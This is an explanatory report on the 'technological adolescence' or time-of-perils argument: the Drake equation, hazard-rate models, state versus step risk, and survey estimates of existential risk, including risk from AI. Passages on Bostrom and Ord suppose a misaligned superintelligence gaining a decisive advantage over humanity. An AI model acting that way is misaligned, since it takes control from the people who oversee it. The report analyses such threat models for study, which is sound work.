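# Technological Adolescence: The Argument That Humanity Is Passing Through a Temporary Period of Extreme Risk, and What It Implies for AI

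## What technological adolescence means and where the idea came from

Technological adolescence is a metaphor for a supposed stage in a civilisation's life when it has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the judgement or institutions to control that power. Writers who use the metaphor hold that humanity entered this stage in the twentieth century, and that the danger will fall steeply if humanity survives the next few decades or centuries. The American astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase. Other writers call the same period a bottleneck, the time of perils or the precipice.

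Nuclear weapons are the usual illustration. Before 1945 no government could have wrecked civilisation in an afternoon. Around 1990, in a commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, Sagan estimated that the world had some 50,000 nuclear weapons. He warned, as transcribed in the blog post *Our Technological Adolescence*, that a tiny fraction of them could cause a nuclear winter, a worldwide change of climate from the smoke and dust of burning cities. Governments built the weapons within one lifetime and added treaties and hotlines later, piecemeal. The danger will be temporary only if they dismantle the arsenals or find a reliable way of never using them.

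Unlike an ordinary disaster, such a danger might leave humanity unable to recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. The definition includes a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. In both cases, people would go on living but lose the good futures once open to them. The Second World War was terrible, but it does not count because humanity recovered.

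Two other easily confused terms describe where the period might lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean having close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. A technologically mature civilisation could still be reckless or cruel, because maturity concerns only capability. A civilisation could also become secure long before it was mature, for instance by agreeing not to pursue certain inventions.

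The image of adolescence blurs this difference. Teenagers grow stronger and (mostly) wiser on roughly the same timetable, and we expect them to come through because we have watched many others do so. We have never watched another civilisation grow up. The dispute is over whether societies mature on anything like a timetable, and the metaphor makes that sound settled. This report therefore uses two plainer terms. "The dangerous period" is the interval itself, and a "bottleneck argument" is any argument that risk is unusually high for a limited time, will fall sharply if we survive, and can be reduced by what we do now.

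### The lifetime of a technical civilisation

The idea grew out of the search for radio signals from other planets. In November 1961 a small conference at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in West Virginia discussed how many civilisations in our galaxy might be able to send or receive such signals. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, set out the method, which he credited mainly to the radio astronomer Frank Drake:

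N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of such civilisations existing now. R is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets per system that suit life. fl is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop the technology. L is the average lifetime, in years, of a civilisation that can and wants to communicate.

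Sagan took ten new stars a year, one for each of the next three terms, and a tenth each for intelligence and technology. The product is 0.1, so the number of civilisations, N, is a tenth of their lifetime in years, L. If civilisations last ten years, the galaxy contains only one, our own. In a 1970 lecture, printed in *Interstellar Communication* (Ponnamperuma and Cameron, eds., 1974), he revised two of the factors, raising intelligence to nearly one and lowering technology to a hundredth. The product stayed at 0.1, but the size of the revisions suggests that the evidence constrained the individual factors only loosely. The estimate depended almost entirely on L, for which there was no evidence.

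The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had already tried to reason about it. His article in *Science* in December 1961, "The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations", listed the ways in which a technical civilisation might end and gave each a lifetime and a probability. The figures were guesses, but they show how his argument worked:

| Fate | Lifetime (years) | Probability | Contribution to the average (years) |
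|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 30 | 0.60 | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| No limit | – | 0 | 0 |

Von Hoerner's article estimates that civilisations last about 6,500 years on average. In this estimate, almost two in three destroy themselves within a century, and the rest fade later for other reasons. Time brought the article to general readers under the headline *Advice from Space*, which fits one of von Hoerner's more hopeful ideas. According to Sagan, he expected methods of avoiding self-destruction to be among the main contents of any first message from the stars.

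Sagan thought the estimate was far too pessimistic. His 1963 paper described two extreme alternatives: a technical civilisation either destroys itself within about a hundred years of reaching the communicative phase, or "learns to live with itself" and may then last for more than a hundred million years. He wrote that a civilisation that survives the first century "will be unlikely to destroy itself afterwards". If a few per cent survive that long, the average lifetime is around ten million years and the galaxy holds about a million civilisations.

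That is a bottleneck argument in nearly its modern form, a dozen years before the first documented use of "technological adolescence". Sagan and von Hoerner both thought that most civilisations might kill themselves quickly. They disagreed about the chance of an unlimited lifetime, which von Hoerner put at zero and Sagan at a few per cent. In his 1970 lecture, Sagan worked through the case in which one civilisation in a hundred survives and lasts a billion years, which makes the average lifetime ten million years. If only one in a million survives, the survivors add just a thousand years to the average, and the galaxy has roughly a hundred civilisations. Such an average depends almost entirely on the few civilisations that survive, so a long average lifetime does not mean that a young civilisation is likely to survive.

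Sagan gave only brief reasons for thinking that the survivors would be safe. Such a society would exercise selection over its own members, so that genetic change could not undermine it, and its technology would cope with shifting continents and perhaps even with the ageing of its sun. These reasons address natural threats and biological decline, but not the possibility that somebody invents a worse weapon centuries or millennia later. Sagan pointed out that the Earth did not yet supply even one example of a civilisation's completed lifetime, and he told his readers to be sceptical.

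*Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), which Sagan based on an earlier book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, brought this reasoning to a much larger public. According to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), von Hoerner, Shklovskii and Sagan all concluded that the precision of Drake's equation depends mainly on L. The 2017 paper applies the same reasoning to biotechnology. Its model would explain why we see no aliens if civilisations commonly develop advanced biotechnology and are destroyed by it before they start to colonise other stars vigorously.

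### Adolescence and perils

The American physicist John Platt had compared the modern age to adolescence by 1965, before Sagan did. Platt (1965) suggested that humanity was "in the middle of a unique transitional crisis, like adolescence", rather than at the start of an endless acceleration, and was moving from an undeveloped scientific society to a fully developed one. He thought the worst might already be passing. He expected the crisis to end mainly because many of the changes were fast approaching physical and economic limits, after which social life would settle into steadier forms, and not because people would become wiser. This is an early version of the idea that technological progress will level off and that life will be calmer when it does.

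In *The Cosmic Connection*, Sagan (1973) argued that human instincts had changed little since the days of hunter-gatherers, while society had changed enormously. People's loyalties had widened from the tribe to the nation and might one day include the whole species, but he doubted whether this would happen before we destroyed ourselves with the forces that our intelligence had released. "If we survive these perilous times", he wrote, even loyalty to all mankind would not be the last step. He also expected "an intimate partnership between organisms and intelligent machines", which he did not list among the dangers.

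The earliest use of "technological adolescence" that can be confidently documented dates from 1975. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a Scientific American article, Sagan and Drake wrote that the galaxy might hold a very large number of civilisations if even a small fraction "pass safely through the early stages of technological adolescence". An earlier instance may well exist, since Sagan reused his favourite phrases in lectures and interviews. The wording shows that the metaphor began as a name for a filter in a calculation, the stage that determines whether L, the Drake equation's term for how long civilisations remain detectable, is short or long.

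Three years later, Sagan used the idea to argue for spending money on radio telescopes. *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978) describes adolescence as something "we are now passing through" and argues that a single message from space would prove that a civilisation can survive it, because the senders had. The message might even contain instructions. In a passage from his 1985 novel *Contact* that Quotewise reproduces, young people who had avoided thinking about tomorrow begin to believe in a benign future after a message arrives. In a well-known scene from the 1997 film, an official panel asks the heroine what one question she would ask the aliens. She says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves.

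A message from another civilisation would be weaker evidence than Sagan hoped. It would show that the chance of survival is above zero, but not how high it is, because we could only hear from survivors. Silence is even harder to interpret. Sagan thought that if a comprehensive search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves first. The astronomers Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice reached a similar view decades later. According to Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence*, they estimated that the galaxy has 36 communicating civilisations, with a range from 4 to 211, and took the lack of any signal as a bad sign for how long our own will last. But we would also hear nothing if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, and in that case silence would not be evidence of how adolescence usually ends.

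The other famous phrase, "time of perils," came last. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) traces it to Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) and quotes the passage. Sagan describes a progression that might occur on many worlds: life, then intelligence, then technology, then the discovery that knowledge of nature can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and get safely through the time of perils, while others perish. Survival in this passage depends on self-restraint, whereas in 1963 Sagan had relied more on an advanced society's competence.

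The phrase has since become a technical term. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, defines the hypothesis more loosely, as the view that we live in a period of unusually high risk. This definition leaves out the drop, although the entry later quotes a list of reasons for expecting one. The omission would matter in an argument because someone could accept that the present is more dangerous than any earlier century and still believe that the danger will never go away.

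### Bottlenecks of population and energy

"Bottleneck" has a separate history in environmental writing, where it can mean something different. The biologist E. O. Wilson used it in *The Future of Life* (2002) for the passage through peak population and peak consumption. He expected the human population to level off around the middle of this century and then decline. Until then, people would put so much pressure on land, water and wild habitats that much of the living world might not survive. Wilson worried mainly about how many other species, and how much of a decent human life, could be preserved. His argument didn't depend on the possibility of human extinction. He also had a measurable reason to expect the pressure to end, falling birth rates, which most writers on existential risk lack.

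Von Hoerner stands somewhere between these two traditions. In a later article, *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), he treated population growth and self-destruction as two present crises, with genetic degeneration to follow as a third. He argued that settling other worlds could not solve the population problem even with perfect technology, and that the remedy had to be found soon and on Earth.

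The astrophysicist Adam Frank connected the environmental bottleneck to the astronomical one. His "sustainability bottleneck", which Centauri Dreams' *Drake Equation* (2015) describes, starts from the fact that civilisations need energy and that using it produces waste. Each year humans harvest about 100 billion megawatt-hours of energy and put 36 billion tons of carbon dioxide into the air. Any species that develops by burning fuel must alter its atmosphere to some degree, and on some planets a small change would be enough to upset the climate. In 2014, Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan proposed modelling a species and its planet as one dynamical system to see which trajectories end in population collapse and which in a long-lived society. They wanted to learn whether the range of paths through the bottleneck is narrow or wide.

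Frank asked why we see no other civilisations and answered that "maybe no one" reaches the other side of the bottleneck (quoted in Ivakhiv, 2015, *Sustainability bottleneck (or, No one here gets out alive?)*). Ivakhiv, who writes on ecology and culture, objected to the emphasis on the species, arguing that the trouble lies in a whole system of production, which can change while the species stays the same. The writer at Centauri Dreams suspected that sustainability was manageable and that war or accident was the more likely end. Frank's bottleneck has one advantage over Sagan's adolescence, which is that heat, carbon and population can be modelled, whereas nobody has found a way to measure a civilisation's maturity. But a population collapse is not in itself an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild.

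### How philosophers took the idea over

The astronomers treated humanity as one case among perhaps a million, and its survival mattered to them chiefly as a clue to L. The British philosopher Derek Parfit focused instead on humanity's own survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he put the idea in its best-known form, "We live during the hinge of history", and added that humanity will survive this period, the most dangerous it will ever face, if people act wisely over the next few centuries.

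In a 2015 talk in Oxford, which MacAskill also quotes, Parfit now thought it fairly likely that no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe. Sagan had seen an empty sky as a warning, but Parfit thought it raised the stakes, because a civilisation that might spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years could come only from us, and "we could blow it".

MacAskill notes that Parfit's written work asserts the claim without arguing for it, but Parfit does give an argument in the talk. He says that history might end in various ways, probably not including nuclear war, and that the simplest is a really large asteroid. To guard against many of these dangers, we need to settle other parts of space, and once we have spread out, the time will be less critical. This is a reason to expect less danger later, but not to think the present is more dangerous than the past, because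 asteroids threatened the Romans just as much. Parfit also conflates living at a dangerous time with living at an influential one, which later writers separate. MacAskill defines the hinge of history by influence, meaning how much good a given amount of resources can be expected to do.

Bostrom supplied the definitions and, gradually, the focus on AI. His paper "Existential Risks" (2002) extended the subject beyond extinction by introducing a category for outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The paper also ranked the possible sudden ends of humanity in rough order of likelihood, though Bostrom cautioned that the order was mainly a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone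 shuts it down, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human).

"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) added technological maturity as the point of reference. Humanity could go extinct before reaching maturity, stagnate permanently below it, reach it in an irretrievably flawed form, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects. Sagan's calculation considered only survival, since a miserable civilisation that can send radio signals still counts towards N. For Bostrom, a civilisation could last a billion years and still be a catastrophe if it stagnated or matured in a flawed form.

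A year later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the prospect of superintelligent machines quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced. Besides the risk of extinction, he worried that the first superintelligence might gain such a decisive advantage that its goals would determine how all the accessible resources of the universe are used. MacAskill associates this view with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He treats it as a separate worldview from Sagan's, centred on lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Superintelligence fits the picture of adolescence less neatly than nuclear weapons do. Nuclear weapons are a power that people must learn not to use, whereas a superintelligence could have aims of its own and, if well made, might help remove the other dangers.

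Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought these ideas together for general readers. He dates the start of the dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, to the first atomic test on 16 July 1945. The book first argues for the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. It then goes through the risks: natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, existing man-made ones such as nuclear war and climate change, and future ones such as engineered pandemics and AI whose goals do not match ours. Its last part proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it.

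Ord expects the Precipice to last a few centuries at most because the present level of risk is unsustainable. Humanity will either bring the risk under control or succumb to it. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the period will end, and a catastrophe would end it too. The hope that humanity will bring the risk under control therefore needs separate support, which Ord looks for in institutions, foresight and a change in how humanity regards its own long future.

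By 2020 the ranking of dangers had also changed. Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, with AI accounting for the largest share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later applied Sagan's phrase to AI. He titled his 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI *The Adolescence of Technology* and opened it with the panel scene from *Contact*.

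## Setting out the argument and the kind of danger it describes

Sagan worried mainly about warheads and Amodei writes about AI, but anyone who argues from humanity's adolescence to what people should do now relies on much the same five premises:

1. Existential risk is unusually high now.
2. If humanity survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.
3. The dangerous period is short.
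4. What people do now can change the odds.
5. The future beyond the dangerous period is worth reaching.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the time of perils hypothesis. Premises 3 and 4 turn it into a bottleneck argument, and premise 5 gives the reason to care about the outcome. The usual conclusion is that reducing existential risk today matters enormously.

Without premise 1, humanity may still have a long future, but there is no reason to single out the present. People who cared about the long run might do better to save their money for a more dangerous century. Without premise 2, surviving this century leads only to another just as dangerous. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, a civilisation that survives this one will complete only four more on average.

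Premise 3 is easier to overlook. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, illustrates it in *High risk, low reward* with an example. A person has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day while a danger lasts, but can expect a long and happy life afterwards. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should spend heavily on safety, because her chance of surviving both days is 64 per cent and removing Saturday's risk would raise it to 80. If the danger lasts for a year, her chance of surviving it is less than one in a billion billion billion. Removing one day's risk would then make no practical difference, and she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

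In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord argues that such a high risk cannot last. Premise 3 has to be the stronger claim that safety is near, because if safety were fifty centuries away, a risk of 20 per cent a century would almost certainly kill us before we reached it.

If premise 4 is false, the others may still be an accurate forecast, but no advice follows from them. Premise 5 can fail in less obvious ways. *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a possible future in which AI serves human purposes well but farmed and wild animals suffer so much that the future is bad on balance. In another, humanity dies out and aliens with similar values settle the same region of space, so little is lost.

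The Rethink Priorities report examines a version of the argument in which AI is both the main danger and the solution. It breaks this version into four main claims and 18 smaller premises, including a moral theory that gives great weight to the size of the future. All 18 are controversial, and the report suggests that a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. Long lists of premises can make an argument look less probable than it is. Five independent premises at 80 per cent each give only 33 per cent together, but real premises are rarely independent, and the report concedes that the argument might not need all 18. Defenders also don't have to think the conclusion probable, because a 10 per cent chance that the argument is right could justify a lot of effort if the future at stake is vast enough. Some people, though, will object to letting small probabilities of huge gains decide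 how they live.

### Hazard rates

The first three premises describe how risk changes over time. The hazard rate measures this. It is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival up to then. If the hazard rates in successive centuries are h1, h2 and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

S = (1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − hn)

The hazard rate for a century assumes survival up to that century, so it can stay constant while the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given century falls. With a constant hazard rate of 20 per cent per century, that chance is 20 per cent for the first century, 16 per cent for the second, and only 2.7 per cent for the tenth, because by then the catastrophe has probably happened already. A graph of these figures would slope downwards and seem to show a passing danger, although anyone alive in the tenth century would face the same risk as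 we do.

Uncertainty can create a similar illusion. Suppose we think it equally likely that the hazard rate is 20 per cent per century forever or 0.1 per cent per century forever. Our best estimate for this century is about 10 per cent. Descendants who had survived ten centuries would reasonably conclude that they probably lived in the safer world, and their estimate would be about 2 per cent. The estimate would have fallen fivefold without the danger changing in either world, whereas Premise 2 requires the danger itself to fall. Neither world supports a bottleneck argument, because survivors in the first face the same danger again and the second had hardly any danger to remove.

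### State risk and step risk

Whether that is plausible depends partly on where the danger comes from. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, whereas humanity incurs a step risk once, when it makes a particular transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), while noting earlier mentions. Asteroids are a state risk because, if nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is another, since each year that governments keep missiles ready adds to the chance that somebody fires them.

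The standard example of a step is the creation of superintelligent AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects total risk to jump when somebody creates the first such system and then probably to stop rising. Either the system will have caused a catastrophe, or it will be aligned (its goals will match ours) and able to prevent another. McAleese derives the second outcome from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, so it holds only if such a system would have enough power, and enough freedom to use it, to remove every other danger.

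The same initial risk of 20 per cent leads to very different futures, depending on what follows:

| Centuries | 20% every century | 20% once, then 1% a century | 20% once, then 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% survive | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 73% | 80% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 49% | 80% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 30% | 79% |

In the first case, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11. In the last, it is 0.8 × 0.9999⁹, or just under 0.80. All three columns begin with the same figure, so we can't work out which future we are in from an estimate of this century's risk, however good. The middle column shows why premise 2 needs the words "very low". Even a risk of 1 per cent a century brings the chance of survival below a half within fifty centuries.

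Time also affects the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose a state carries a 20 per cent risk over a century, with a constant hazard rate. If humanity leaves it after fifty years, the risk falls to about 10.6 per cent, because the chance of surviving each half-century is √0.8, or 89.4 per cent. The risk of a step needn't fall when the step takes less time. If building a superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk, finishing in fifty years rather than a hundred may leave that risk unchanged, and rushing could easily raise it. Disputes about haste and delay in AI therefore depend heavily on which kind of risk people have in mind.

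Many real dangers combine transition risk and state risk. The invention of the atomic bomb was a transition, but most of its danger has come from the decades of armed confrontation that followed. AI could follow the same pattern. If many governments and companies can build dangerous systems, the first safe system will not end the danger unless somebody uses it to restrain the others or protect against them. Nuclear war also shows that a human-made danger can behave mainly like a state risk. The EA Forum argument that most existential risk lies in transitions, because a large share of it is human-made, is therefore too quick.

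### Other shapes

The simplest picture that fits the first three premises is a single step followed by calm. Another is a hump, in which the hazard rate climbs, peaks and gradually declines, with no one event to mark the end. *High risk, low reward* discusses an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that produces this curve because growth first adds to the danger and later leads a richer society to spend more on safety. A hump can satisfy premises 2 and 3 only if it is narrow and falls a long way. A decline that took a thousand years would be too slow, closer to the year in Thorstad's example than to the weekend.

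Humanity might also face a series of steps. Rethink Priorities lists one possible future in which aligned AI brings us through the present danger but we fail at a later "great filter", a hurdle that few civilisations clear. In another, AI speeds up the development of further risky technologies, such as bioengineering. Five steps that each carry a 20 per cent risk would leave a 33 per cent chance of survival. If a new step of this kind came every century without end, the series would be no safer than a permanent state risk of 20 per cent per century.

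Humanity could survive an endless series of dangerous technologies if the risk from each one shrank quickly enough. If each is half as dangerous as the one before (20 per cent, then 10, then 5), the chance of surviving all of them is about 65 per cent. But if the first risk is divided by two, then three, then four (20 per cent, then 10, then 6.7, then 5), the chance of survival drops to about 34 per cent after a hundred steps and keeps falling towards zero. So the risk has to fall quickly, and showing that each new technology will be safer than the last isn't enough.

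The last possibility is that risk rises steadily, which causes the most trouble for people who accept premise 1. They usually say that risk is high because new technologies have given us unprecedented power to destroy. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. This doesn't prove that it will, since technology can also improve our defences. But the usual defence of premise 1, taken alone, counts against premise 2, so anyone who holds both needs a separate explanation of why risk will start to fall.

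Some of these shapes can occur in sequence. The astronomers Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, modelled the lifetimes of civilisations with two transitions, one at an age of 1,000 years and one at 10,000. They used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for describing how long organisms and machines last. Its hazard rate at age t is

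h(t) = (k/tₛ) × (t/tₛ)^(k−1)

where tₛ sets the timescale and k sets the direction. The hazard rate rises with age if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. Balbi and Ćirković chose these values, from which the hazard rates follow:

| Age in years | k | tₛ (years) | Hazard rate | What they suppose is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | Climbs from zero to 0.2% a year | Civilisations meet obstacles and existential threats |
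| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | Constant at 0.01% a year | Only random outside catastrophes remain |
| Over 10,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 | Falls from 0.002% a year | Artificial life or very durable artefacts take over |

They then simulated ten million lifetimes. The median was about 800 years, but more than 100,000 exceeded a million years. The model matches Sagan's earlier picture, in which most civilisations die young and a small minority last almost indefinitely, and adds a proper distribution of lifetimes.

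However, Balbi and Ćirković assumed both transitions, including the twentyfold drop at 1,000 years, and they present the model as an illustration, not a prediction. The lifetimes they model are also those of technosignatures, the detectable signs of technology, which can outlast the beings who made them. A probe still drifting between the stars long after its builders had died would count as a success. The model therefore does not support premise 2. But its hazard rate peaks just before it drops, which raises the possibility that a civilisation in the dangerous period would see its risk rise steadily and could not tell from the trend whether safety was close or would never come.

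### Danger with no clear moment of passage

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also destroy civilisation gradually, without a single step that survivors could identify afterwards. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence, that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems trivial.

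A scenario set in 2040 shows how this might happen without any machine seizing power. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and used them to attack power grids, and surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but the economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so a failure in one strains the others.

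Accumulation differs from an ordinary state risk because the damage carries over. Surviving the last century without an asteroid strike doesn't change the danger of one in this century. With accumulation, the hazard rate rises as institutions weaken, so a long run of narrow escapes may be a sign of exhaustion rather than strength. This makes early action more valuable. If the total risk over a century is 20 per cent, stopping the process halfway through cuts it to about 5.4 per cent when the hazard rate climbs from zero in proportion to time, compared with about 10.6 per cent when the rate is constant.

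The accumulative hypothesis fits premise 4 well, because ordinary work on fraud, privacy or unemployment would reduce existential risk too. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to apply. Societies could repair the damage and become resilient again, but they would have to keep repairing it for as long as they used the technology, and nobody could say when the dangerous period had ended.

Kasirzadeh offers the 2040 scenario as a thought experiment and does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. AI could plausibly make societies poorer, angrier and more fragile. It is harder to believe that the resulting collapse would be permanent, since societies have often rebuilt after wars and depressions.

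## Estimating how dangerous the present period is

Calling the present unusually dangerous requires a comparison with the past. Until the twentieth century, nearly all the risk of human extinction came from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. The fossil record gives an upper bound on that risk.

### The natural baseline

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived the limit from one fact, that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

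e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction were high, humanity would be unlikely to have survived this long. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving until now would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly no higher than that. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so that figure is a likely but less certain upper limit. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits are roughly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

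The true natural risk may be even lower. Other evidence also fits these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years.

One objection to this reasoning is that nobody would be here to make the estimate if humanity had died out early. Suppose every species like ours took exactly 200,000 years to produce someone who could date fossils. Every such person would then find that their species had survived for at least 200,000 years, whether their world was safe or dangerous, so they could learn nothing about the risk from that record.

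Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the objection depends on that rigid timetable. If scientists can appear early by luck, then in a dangerous world the few lineages that produce any will mostly have done so fast. In one of their examples, extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and scientists normally take a million years to appear, so the few lineages that produce scientists do so after only about 1,000 years on average. A long record is therefore still evidence of safety. When the arrival of observers is a single chance event, the correction raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. It can be much larger if early observers are almost impossible, but that assumption seems too confident, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

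None of this limits the risks we have made ourselves. Applying the same method to the 81 years since the first atomic test gives a one-in-ten ceiling of about 2.8 per cent a year, or 94 per cent a century, which rules out almost nothing. The absence of a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity is some evidence about the risk of wars that size, because we could have lived to observe one. The selection effect prevents us from reasoning the same way about extinction, which we could never have observed.

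Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how easily human-made risk could exceed natural risk with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious ceiling on yearly natural extinction risk. But this calculation combines an assumed chance of extinction with Kennedy's impression of the odds of war. The remaining evidence for premise 1 is largely what people believe.

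### Asking people

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on this figure, partly because people who attend such a conference are likely to be worried already. A more recent survey suggests that this selection effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving for a talk at Harvard typically put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at around 50 per cent. AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though the Harvard question added the condition that AI development goes unimpeded.

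Ord's one in six is one person's considered judgement. The supporting table in *The Precipice* gives 1 in 10 for misaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. All natural risks together come to 1 in 10,000, close to the tightest upper bound above. Ord meant the figures as rough orders of magnitude. As McAleese points out, the 1 in 10 for AI assumes that humanity will work hard on the problem, so it is not an estimate of the risk without that effort.

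The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the most serious attempt to improve on such guesses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October and brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how it worked. About 170 people first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then argued in mixed groups, and they could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Rewarding accuracy was impractical for questions such as extinction in 2100, so on some questions they paid people for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

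After months of debate, superforecasters still put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent, while specialists put it at 6 per cent. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do.

Forecasters' accuracy so far does not show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither superforecasters nor specialists were clearly more accurate over all the questions that had come due, and that people's accuracy had little to do with how much long-run risk they expected. Both groups badly underestimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. Superforecasters had put it at 2.3 per cent and specialists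 at 8.6 per cent.

### The figures from 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published the newest large survey of researchers, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10 per cent replied. It asked them for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

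The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That could bias the answers in either direction, since an optimist may expect very powerful AI and also expect it to turn out well.

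The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters called LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts this chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

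| Who answered | Year | Outcome | By | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 19% | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
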